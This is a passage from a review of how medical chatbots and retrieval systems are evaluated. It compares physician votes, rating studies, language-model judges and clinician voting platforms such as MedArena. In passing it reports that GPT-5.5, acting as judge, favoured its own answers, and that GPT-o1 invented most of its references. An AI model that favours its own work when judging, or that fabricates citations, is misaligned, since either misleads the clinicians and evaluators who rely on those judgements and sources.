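Retrieval can still be useful for strong models. Hospitals want it for recent dosing changes, their own protocols and patients' records, none of which exam questions test.

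Even after the repair, 36% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited were irrelevant in a set of JAMA cases that experts checked. Searching with the model's own first answer can also reinforce a mistake. In one child's case, the first answer favoured parvovirus, so the search returned material on parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

### Forty skin cases

Kim and colleagues also ran a small blinded evaluation in which two dermatology residents assessed lists of possible diagnoses for 40 real patients, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The top three suggestions included an appropriate diagnosis in 85% of cases with improved retrieval, 75% with standard retrieval and 72.5% with none. The 10-point gap between the two kinds of retrieval is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 25.

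The residents also recorded whether each list missed a severe or urgent diagnosis from the patient's record. All three versions did so in 6 of the 40 cases, though with so few cases the true rates could still differ. If clinicians had instead chosen between lists, they might well have favoured improved retrieval for its extra appropriate diagnoses, and their votes would not have shown that it missed severe or urgent diagnoses just as often.

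### When the answer is in the documents

Retrieval did much better in a study whose questions came from the document being searched. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on cancer of the mouth and tested five models with and without passages from it. The search found the right section 92% of the time. Three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer from the guideline, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.61 points with retrieval.

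This resembles an open-book exam in which the book certainly contains the answers, and the paper calls the basic result unsurprising. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* reports a similar result. The system searched LiverTox, a reference work on drugs that damage the liver, and found relevant entries for all 25 questions. Three liver specialists rated GPT-4o with retrieval highest overall among six systems and two versions of GPT-4o without retrieval lowest.

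Retrieval may help mainly when the collection holds the answer and the search finds it, which would explain the contrast with the earlier results. A doctor asking about velotrine would get a good answer from a system that searches drug labels, but a system that searches millions of research articles might return studies of other antibiotics.

Vollmer and colleagues also found that weaker models gained more from retrieval when a language model did the scoring. Mistral Small 3.2 gained 0.94 points and GPT-5 only 0.30. Part of this apparent difference may arise because strong models already score near the top of the scale. GPT-5 averaged 4.18 out of 5 without retrieval. DeepSeek-V3.2, another strong model, gained just 0.36 points on the main questions, but on 25 further questions, where it started lower, it gained 1.24, as much as Mistral did.

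### Experts could tell which answers used retrieval

The researchers in the German study tried to hide from the surgeons which answers had used the guideline. Before the paired round of scoring, they deleted citations and mentions of the guideline from every answer. They then asked the surgeons to guess, for each answer, whether the model had had access to the guideline. The surgeons got 98.5% of 1,498 guesses right.

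Length was probably one clue, since answers averaged 264 words with retrieval and 484 without. The surgeons also had the reference answer, so they could see which answers followed the guideline closely. Vollmer and colleagues think experts can recognise well-grounded answers however carefully the citations are removed. They treated the surgeons' scores as supporting evidence only. One system with retrieval averaged 3.80 in an earlier round and 4.78 in this one, a rise they consider consistent with raters expecting such answers to be good.

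The comparison by Mingole and colleagues was also blinded, but they report no check of this kind. If their judges did recognise the retrieval answers, they evidently did not favour them for it. This doubt is more serious when retrieval wins, because judges who believe in retrieval may favour its answers without reading them closely.

### Studies with a language model as judge

Because the blinding had failed, Vollmer and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, score the answers without being told which had used retrieval. Its scores showed an accuracy gain of 0.64 points, close to the surgeons' 0.61. The model also checked each answer for content that was made up or that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge. With retrieval, the share of answers with such content fell from 42% to 4% overall and dropped steeply for every model tested, including GPT-5 (from 28%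 to 4%).

This is the strongest safety result for retrieval in any of these studies. However, as the paper acknowledges, the judge could have agreed with the surgeons because it shared their bias. The guideline also dates from March 2021, so correct newer advice could count as an error. In the first round of the study, the surgeons had flagged far fewer answers, between 1.3% and 11.3% depending on the system. They flagged the system with guideline access (7.3%) more often than three of the four models without it. The two rounds used different procedures, so neither result refutes the other, but they give quite different estimates of how much retrieval reduces dangerous content.

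In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the judge instead of clinicians. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each answered 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, once without documents and once with the relevant guideline excerpts. The researchers selected the excerpts themselves, so a failed search could not affect the results. GPT-5.2 then compared each answer with answers from three anaesthesiologists. With the excerpts, GPT-4o's win rate over the anaesthesiologists rose from 79.4% to 91.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 95.1% to 97.1%.

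The two versions of each model never met. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate what would have happened, if one scale of quality explains all the judgements. GPT-4o won 81 of 102 comparisons without excerpts and 93 with them, so the difference in strength is

$$\ln\frac{93}{9}-\ln\frac{81}{21}\approx0.99$$

and the version with excerpts would beat the version without in about 73% of direct comparisons. That is a clear lead, but it is an extrapolation from judgements about other pairs.

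The judge, GPT-5.2, was likely to favour the answers written with excerpts because it used the same guidelines as its standard. The anaesthesiologists had no access to the guidelines and could write only two or three sentences. In some comparisons, GPT-5.2 was also judging its own answers. It also tended to choose the second answer. When it compared two answers by the same model under the same conditions, it picked the second in 58% to 76% of the cases where it named a winner. The researchers randomised the order, but with only 34 questions this tendency still adds a good deal of noise.

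*MRAG* (2026) used GPT-4 to judge head-to-head comparisons of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with and without retrieval, and medical experts checked some of the judgments. Retrieval made the answers more useful but harder to read.

In one study, clinicians and a language model both judged the answers and disagreed about what retrieval had improved. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026), seven specialist nurses scored eight pairs of answers, giving each answer up to 30 points across six qualities. Retrieval raised the average total from 21.5 to 24.2, but 2.2 of the 2.7 points came from one item on whether the answer gave its sources. The difference in accuracy was 0.16 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance.

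The language model judge was GPT-4o with retrieval, one of the two systems being compared. It scored all 17 pairs and rated the answers with retrieval 0.76 points higher for accuracy and 0.65 points higher for sources. If the researchers had used only its scores, they would have reported that retrieval made the answers more accurate. The nurses, who had a median of 20 years' experience, mostly noticed that the answers now cited sources.

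### What votes and statement checks contribute

Kim and colleagues needed about 400 judgements per question, and Mingole and colleagues needed one. The extra judgements show whether the fault lies in the search or in how the model uses the retrieved passages. If the search returns nothing relevant, a better prompt won't help much, and if the model ignores good passages, a larger collection won't either. The experts' relevance judgements were also used to train the filter. A vote for the baseline doesn't locate the fault or provide similar training data.

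Checking each statement also catches errors that a reader would miss. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers can contain false statements even with retrieval, and argues for tracing each claim in a long answer back to a source. Clinicians who have a couple of minutes to compare two polished answers can't trace 20 claims in each.

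But a count of false statements ignores how serious each one is. A stray remark about a comic-book character and a doubled dose each count as one. The list of essential facts also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. For the exam questions, GPT-4o chose the facts, and a medical student who checked seven questions agreed with 81% of its choices. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone could find the important advice in the answer. Clinicians weigh all of this when they choose between answers, along with qualities that nobody thought to list.

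An overall win rate can also hide differences between kinds of question. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) compared answers with and without retrieval on questions about the research literature. Answers with retrieval were better on questions that set precise conditions or required combining findings from several studies, but answers without it remained competitive for high-level summaries.

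Clinicians' votes and checks of the answers' statements are most informative when they cover the same pairs. If clinicians prefer the retrieval answers and a check finds fewer false statements and omissions in them, retrieval has probably improved the medical content. If the check finds no difference, the clinicians are more likely responding to citations, length or style. Mingole and colleagues had 136 Gemini pairs in which the judges preferred the baseline answer. Checking the statements in even 20 of them could have shown whether the judges rejected the retrieval answers for their medical content or their writing.

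## Blinded trials of clinical search tools against general models

Doctors choose between finished products rather than between the same model with and without retrieval. Two studies in June 2026 each compared OpenEvidence with three leading general models. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence to all three in one study but scored it below all three in the other. The general models could search the web in both studies, so neither shows what retrieval contributes. However, the studies differ in so many ways that they are a good test of how far a result depends on an evaluation's design.

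### OpenEvidence on its own users' questions

Feng and colleagues used questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. They left out follow-up questions and requests for translation or paperwork, sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, and had a language model reword them slightly to protect privacy. Half of the questions included information about a patient. Their published examples include whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy and what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

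The 149 practising physicians each judged about eight pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, and could call the answers equal. They made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. The table gives each system's win difference (wins minus losses) in percentage points. The last column shows results from physicians who saw citations, and the other columns show results from those who saw only the text.

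| Which answer is ... | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence, citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 | 35.7 |
| more useful for care | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 | 46.2 |
| better sourced | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 | 59.3 |
| more complete | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 | 51.6 |
| easier to verify | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 | 59.7 |

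OpenEvidence led on all five questions, and its leads are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). The 95% interval for its lead on accuracy was 18 to 31 points. Claude's and Gemini's scores were too close to zero to tell whether they were above or below it, and GPT-5.5 was clearly last. The first four numbers in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because each win for one system is a loss for another.

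OpenEvidence had a lead of 25 points but won fewer than half of its comparisons on accuracy. Physicians preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of cases, to Gemini in 41% and to Claude in 38%. It lost to GPT-5.5 in 15% of cases and tied with it in 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's lead fell to 9.6 points on accuracy but was still 19.9 on usefulness for care.

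The paper reproduces one pair of answers, which may show why large differences in accuracy were uncommon. Asked which blood tests a patient needs each year after weight-loss surgery, both tools listed vitamin B12, folate, iron, vitamin D, calcium and parathyroid hormone. The answers differ mainly in layout, amount of explanation and rarer tests such as selenium.

Physicians who judged the same pair agreed only modestly (kappa values were low), but individual differences largely average out across 149 physicians. Feng and colleagues recalculated the interval for OpenEvidence's accuracy lead as if they had sampled physicians instead of questions, and it hardly changed.

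### Who ran the survey

OpenEvidence approached Feng's group three days after the rival study came out, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), a report for the health news site STAT. The preprint followed less than two weeks later. None of its authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance. But the company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians.

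OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the survey. The rate was 1.6% among active users of the product and 1.0% among physicians who had never had an account. Such a low response rate makes it hard to say which physicians the result applies to, though it doesn't favour one system by itself, because the software still drew the pairs at random. Physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may also like its style of answer more than those who don't.

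The source of the questions may matter more. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors divide their questions the same way, they send OpenEvidence the questions it handles well.

Feng and colleagues could partly check this, because their physicians also compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test made by OpenAI. On those questions, OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy and by 19 to 28 points on the other four criteria. Its accuracy lead was smaller than on questions from its own users, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 389 comparisons.

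Feng and colleagues aren't surprised by the overall result, since OpenEvidence has tuned its product for these users. The general models received each question with little medical prompting, roughly as a doctor would use them in an ordinary chat window. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Longer answers did better

The next table splits each system's accuracy results by whether its answer was longer or shorter than the one beside it. It combines results from physicians who saw citations and those who didn't.

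| System | Win difference when longer | Win difference when shorter | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 | −10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 | −9.7 |

Every system did 19 to 32 points better when its answer was the longer one. The midpoint between a system's results with longer and shorter answers roughly estimates its result at equal length, assuming that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which explains much of its last place. At equal length, it would trail by about 11 points instead of about 20, close to the other two general models. OpenEvidence would still lead, so length explains little of its first place.

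Unlike the researchers in the legal study, Feng and colleagues didn't rewrite answers to change their length, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of content. A longer answer may win because it includes more of what the doctor needs. This is most likely for completeness, where GPT-5.5 was 41 points behind when its answer was shorter and 29 points ahead when it was longer.

### Can physicians tell which system wrote an answer?

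OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points higher among the physicians who saw citations, although the citations didn't change the text of the answers. Only 49 physicians were in that group, and the 95% interval for that 11-point difference runs from roughly 1 to 21 points. The lead on ease of verification more than doubled, from 26 to 60 points.

Citations could have this effect in at least three ways. Physicians may have looked at the sources and found good reason to trust the answer, been impressed by a list of well-known journals without checking them, or recognised OpenEvidence from the kind of sources it cites. The first is a real benefit of the product and the third is a failure of blinding, but all three would produce the same votes.

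The sources OpenEvidence cites probably exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the cited articles supported OpenEvidence's claims, which a physician judging its accuracy would need to know.

Physicians with an OpenEvidence account put it 33.8 points ahead on accuracy, compared with 22.6 points among those without one. Users may have recognised its answers or found the familiar layout easier to read. But familiarity can't explain the whole lead, because physicians who had never had an account also preferred OpenEvidence.

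Feng and colleagues didn't ask physicians to guess which system had written each answer, so nobody knows how well the blinding worked. Removing citations may not have been enough to hide the system's identity. It wasn't enough in the German guideline study, although the surgeons there also had a reference answer to compare against.

Some earlier researchers didn't attempt blinding. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), Low, Jackson and colleagues had nine physicians grade answers to 50 questions with the systems' names visible, because the structure of the answers would have identified them anyway. The physicians judged 58% of answers from ChatRWD, a tool that runs new analyses of patient records, to be relevant and based on evidence, compared with 24% from OpenEvidence and 2% to 10% from three general models. Several of the researchers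 worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, and the team chose only questions that could be answered by comparing groups of patients. General models have since improved greatly and gained web search, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) compared blinded with unblinded ratings. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each put five real clinical problems to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, asking up to ten questions per problem, and rated the answers knowing which system wrote each one. In a second stage, each physician submitted five new problems. Researchers ran these through the same systems, put the answers into a common format, added one written by a person, and sent all four back without identifying their sources. The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

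This comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding, because the problems, the person writing the prompts and the format also changed. Knowing the system's name could have raised ratings in the first stage, and tidier formatting could have raised them by a similar amount in the second, hiding any effect of blinding. The study was also small. According to the paper's own calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more, assuming ratings had a standard deviation of one point. A direct test would show physicians identical answers with the true name, a false name or no name, assigned at random.

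Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that 65% of GPT-o1's references didn't exist, while OpenEvidence invented none. Yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, and across all three systems, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to source quality. When physicians in comparison studies prefer answers with citations, it is therefore less likely that they do so because they have checked them.

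### Language models as judges of the same pairs

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the pairs that the physicians had seen, without citations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings agree on $c$ of them,

$$\tau=\frac{c-(6-c)}{6}$$

Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. This means they agreed on about 4.4, 3.8 and 2.4 of the six pairs, respectively, compared with three expected from random ranking. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. Combining the three judges didn't help (tau −0.07).

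GPT-5.5 can't have agreed with physicians about the best system on every criterion, although Feng and colleagues write that the models generally did. Physicians always ranked OpenEvidence first. Any judge that did the same would agree with them on at least three pairs of systems, so its tau could not be negative, as GPT-5.5's was on at least one criterion. The models also gave more extreme verdicts than the physicians. They judged with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might improve their performance.

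### The rival study

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the study that prompted OpenEvidence's survey, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two products made for clinicians, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. Their first draft relied on exam questions and HealthBench, with an OpenAI model as the grader. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the best-scoring systems, and that no physician had judged the answers blind.

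The researchers then added 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during routine care. They also added Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. Twelve physicians scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing the systems' names. Three physicians scored each answer, which produced 1,800 sets of scores.

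The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62. Google's summary averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Even if each physician counts as a single observation, such a one-sided result would occur by chance about once in 2,000 studies.

As in the study by Feng and colleagues, individual physicians didn't agree closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their scores for an answer were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but two random scores on a four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time.

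Physicians could also flag an answer as harmful, and Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between systems. A hundred questions are too few to show that the systems are equally safe. If one system gave harmful answers to six questions and another to two others, the binomial test would give $p=0.29$.

The physicians' optional comments on low-scoring answers suggest there may have been a difference. When the researchers sorted the comments by type of error, 12 said OpenEvidence had omitted something critical to safety, compared with two to four for each general model. Another 13 called OpenEvidence's answers disorganised. The researchers devised the categories afterwards, and up to three physicians could comment on the same fault, so these counts are only a reason to investigate further.

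### Criticism and replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. The study's senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's and institution's rules.

The company also argued that general models had seen the public test questions during training, and that HealthBench rewards style. In one example it gave, its answer lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski compares the company's criticisms with the published reviews and confirms that the researchers added the physician test only after reviewers had objected to the other tests. That is how peer review should work. The added test also addresses both complaints, because its questions were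 private and physicians scored the answers. Kucharski also recalls that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

UpToDate's objection that outsiders can't reproduce the result is stronger, because the researchers published only sample questions. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, released all of their questions, answers and ratings.

### What could explain the reversal

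| | Feng and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of a hospital's GPT system |
| Judges | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty | 12 physicians at one institution, with no known matching |
| Task | Compare two answers on five criteria | Score one answer on four scales and flag harm |
| Display | Same formatting for every system | Each system's own formatting |
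| Source of OpenEvidence's answers | Direct software connection, June 2026 | Website, February 2026 |
| Outside interests | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians | OpenEvidence alleges a competing product, and the researchers say they disclosed their interests |

Newer general models can't explain why the two studies' results differ, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model scored well above OpenEvidence in one study but did worse than it in the other.

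General models have also won side-by-side comparisons, so the choice between comparison and isolated rating may not explain the conflicting results, though Feng and colleagues mention it as a possibility, citing the legal research in which rubrics did worse. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), seven breast cancer specialists saw three treatment plans together for each of 20 invented patients, with citations removed. They ranked ChatGPT-5 Thinking first in 135 of 140 rankings, ahead of OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a clinical tool certified as a medical device in the European Union. They also rated it 4.4 out of 5 for safety, against 2.9 for OpenEvidence and 2.6 for Prof. Valmed. Because these judges were specialists in the subject, the result also shows that matching physicians to questions doesn't guarantee a win for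 clinical tools.

Studies that score answers separately have also had mixed results. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found that ChatGPT-4o was fully accurate more often than OpenEvidence on questions about heart valve treatment. However, Palmer reports that clinical tools did better than general models on NOHARM, a test that scores recommendations by the harm they could cause. The test's makers found severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models.

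The source of the questions probably explains part of the reversal. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians asked short questions and that those in the other study were far longer. That difference isn't obvious in the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed, none of which is longer than a sentence. Both studies also used HealthBench, but in one, language models scoring with a rubric favoured the general models, and in the other, physicians comparing answers favoured OpenEvidence. This suggests that the questions don't explain the whole reversal, although the two studies used different samples of HealthBench and different versions of most of the systems.

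Another possibility is that OpenEvidence's answers differed between the studies. Freudenberg and colleagues collected theirs in late summer 2025, when OpenEvidence averaged 322 words and ChatGPT 927. When Feng and colleagues collected theirs in June 2026, OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's. Length strongly affected the votes, so this change in relative length could have shifted the result substantially. The most common complaint about OpenEvidence in the NYU study was missing content, which fits this explanation.

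Layout may have added to the effect. A reviewer asked Vishwanath and colleagues to consider matching length and format across systems. They declined because doctors see each product in its own layout, and a confusing layout is a real fault. That makes sense for choosing a product, but it means the scores combine medical content with presentation. Keeping the original layouts also makes systems easier to recognise, and physicians who use GPT or OpenEvidence at work may prefer the style they know. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score is a plain average of the four scales, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall scores. Poor layout alone therefore doesn't explain its position, unless it also lowered the physicians' opinion of the content.

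Elhassan and colleagues also found that surface features explained slightly more of clinicians' preferences than differences in safety did. This makes length and layout more plausible as causes, although neither June study deliberately varied them.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by collecting one set of answers and changing one feature of the evaluation at a time. They would take questions from both OpenEvidence and a hospital's GPT system and put them all to every product in the same week. An independent group would recruit physicians and randomly assign them to compare answers side by side or score them one at a time, with either uniform formatting or each product's own. All the physicians would use the same criteria, so researchers could convert the individual scores into wins, losses and ties and compare them with the side-by-side results.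 At the end, each physician would guess which system wrote each answer.

If physicians preferred OpenEvidence when comparing answers but scored it lower when rating the same answers one at a time, the difference would be due to the task. If the winner changed with the source of the questions, the results of both original studies could be correct for their own users. Adding a set of answers rewritten to equal length would test whether length caused the difference.

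Such a study needn't be very large. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. If a system wins 41% of its comparisons and loses 16%, which is roughly OpenEvidence's record on accuracy, the variance of one vote is

$$\sigma^2=0.41+0.16-(0.41-0.16)^2\approx0.51$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $d$ in the win difference between two conditions, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

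votes. For a shift of 20 points, $d$ is 0.2 and $n$ is about 200. The true number would be somewhat higher, because each physician casts several votes and the researchers would also want to know whether the causes interact. Even so, the 1,156 comparisons that Feng and colleagues collected in under a week suggest that it is feasible.

Feng and colleagues published the answers from their study, so another group could begin the experiment by having physicians score them one at a time on the NYU scales to see whether OpenEvidence still came first. Having physicians compare the NYU answers side by side would need the hospital's cooperation because its questions are private.

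## Large platforms where clinicians vote and rate

On MedArena, the voting website run by Wu and colleagues, clinicians ask their own questions, whereas researchers supplied the questions in the two June studies. Two randomly chosen models answer each question. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician asked follow-up questions before voting, so those votes covered the whole exchange.

Clinicians using MedArena judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted to find out. Someone else reading a question about propofol may not be able to tell whether the asker wanted a number or an explanation. In this respect, MedArena resembles practice more closely than studies in which clinicians judge answers to other people's questions.

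Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on twelve models. American clinicians had to sign in with their national provider number or an account at Doximity, a professional network that checks licences. Of those who stated their profession, over 84% were physicians. About a third of the questions were about medical knowledge, another third about treatment, and about a fifth about diagnosing a case. Most clinicians voted only a few times, so the preferences of a small group who voted often strongly affect the results. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now well behind the best ones, so the voting patterns are more useful than the ranking.

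### Votes without a winner

Wu and colleagues don't report how many votes were ties or "neither", but their win rates allow a rough estimate. If every vote had a winner, the average win rate, weighted by how often each model appeared, would be 50%, because each vote would give one model a win and the other a loss. In their table of ten models, only the top two won more than half of their comparisons, and the simple average is 38%. If the models appeared about equally often, about 76% of votes (twice the average) had a winner and about 24% did not. The share without a winner would be smaller if the strongest models appeared more often than the others.

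It matters whether those votes were ties or rejections. Wu and colleagues print five comments from clinicians about accuracy, two of which begin "Both are wrong". In one of the two, a model had mistaken brain tissue under the microscope for liver. Another clinician wrote "Both pretty good" about a different pair.

Wu and colleagues ranked the models using the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent a "neither" vote. An analyst has to drop such votes or count them as ties, and Wu and colleagues don't explain which they did. Either way, the ranking doesn't show that both answers may be dangerous.

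### The reasons clinicians gave

Clinicians explained 153 of their votes, just under 10%. Wu and colleagues had a language model sort the explanations by topic. About a third concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines. Clarity and presentation accounted for 60% of the reasons when clinicians wanted help explaining something to a patient, while depth and detail accounted for 75% when they wanted a document or template.

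These figures don't show that doctors value detail more than accuracy. The comments explain why a doctor preferred one answer to the other, and accuracy can decide a vote only if the doctor sees a difference in it. A doctor who would never accept a wrong dose might still mention detail more often, because most pairs contained no error that the doctor noticed. The clinicians who commented may also have had unusual reasons for their votes.

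Many clinicians probably didn't read both answers in full. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, or about 1,300 words for the two together. Reading that much takes about five and a half minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and only about one in ten took that long. Some may have read part of the answers while they were still appearing. Skimming favours answers whose main points stand out, though doctors also skim at work.

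### Bold text and lists

To estimate how much presentation affected the votes, Wu and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(a-b)-\sum_j\beta_j x_j\right)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two models' strengths, $x_j$ is the difference between the answers in style feature $j$, measured in standard deviations, and $\beta_j$ is that feature's weight in the votes. The last column of the table converts each weight into the win rate for an answer with one standard deviation more of that feature than the other answer, all else being equal.

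| Feature | Weight $\beta$ | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Only bold text and lists had statistically significant effects. Clinicians favoured answers with more bold text and disliked those with more list items. One praised an answer for giving more information "instead of just a list".

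Length had no clear effect in this model, although the preferred answers were typically about 15% longer. Longer answers also tend to contain more bold text and list items, which makes the effects of these features harder to separate. The interval for length extends to a win rate of 58%, so this result is compatible with the clear advantage that longer answers had in the study by Feng and colleagues.

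The ranking barely changed when Wu and colleagues removed the estimated effects of style. The correlation between the original and adjusted ratings was 0.96, and they conclude that superficial features don't drive the ranking. That is a fair conclusion about the order of the models. But a correlation stays high even if all the gaps shrink in proportion, and here they did shrink. Before the adjustment, the best model was 257 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came ninth of ten. Afterwards the best model was only 178 points ahead of it, about 30% less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also swapped places at the top of the table. (The paper's text describes a different change at the top, because it includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the tables leave out.)

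### Citations that don't support the text

MedArena is a poor test of whether clinicians prefer answers with citations. Only three of its twelve models could cite web sources, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of citations from the effect of the model that wrote the answer. A few comments show clinicians paying attention to sources. One clinician noticed that a model had cited a reference that didn't exist, and another wrote "Would prefer B, but sources not given".

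*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had more suitable data, although the voters were members of the public and few of their questions were about health. Its website let anyone compare two models that could search the web, and collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations; the number of citations had a weight of 0.209 in a Bradley–Terry model like the one above.

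The researchers then checked about 800 conversations in more detail. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it and classified the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer with one standard deviation more of either kind wins about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

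Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking them. But no experiment varied the citations, and voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons, such as broader coverage. The irrelevant pages were often close to the topic or supported a slightly different claim, so voters would have had to open the links and read carefully to notice.

The physicians in the Israeli hospital study were no more satisfied with a system that cited real sources than with one that invented most of them, which suggests that many didn't check the sources. Doctors may be better at spotting an unsuitable source in their own field, but one who doesn't know velotrine could easily accept a dose with a citation to a trial of a different antibiotic.

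Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general Chatbot Arena site, where voters weren't expecting a search tool. They turned off the citations. The version with search won 143 comparisons, the version without won 156, and 245 were ties. The version with search did better on questions that asked for a specific fact. The pattern was similar in the medical studies, where retrieval helped most when the answer could be found.

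On the Search Arena site, Gemini without search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. These voters brought questions suited to web search, and they could see the citations. The opponents were also different models. Any of these changes could explain why search did better there, so the result doesn't show how much of its advantage came from better content rather than visible citations.

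### Votes and safety scores for the same answers

Researchers can test whether votes reflect safety if clinicians also score the answers for harm. MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform used by researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, collects both votes and scores. Clinicians write hypothetical cases, many with a trap, and compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also score answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, −1 means it has notable problems, and +2 means it is strong.

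In August 2026, Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 comparisons made on this platform by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. They concluded that clinicians' preferences are "a poor proxy for clinical safety". *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier version of the study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons.

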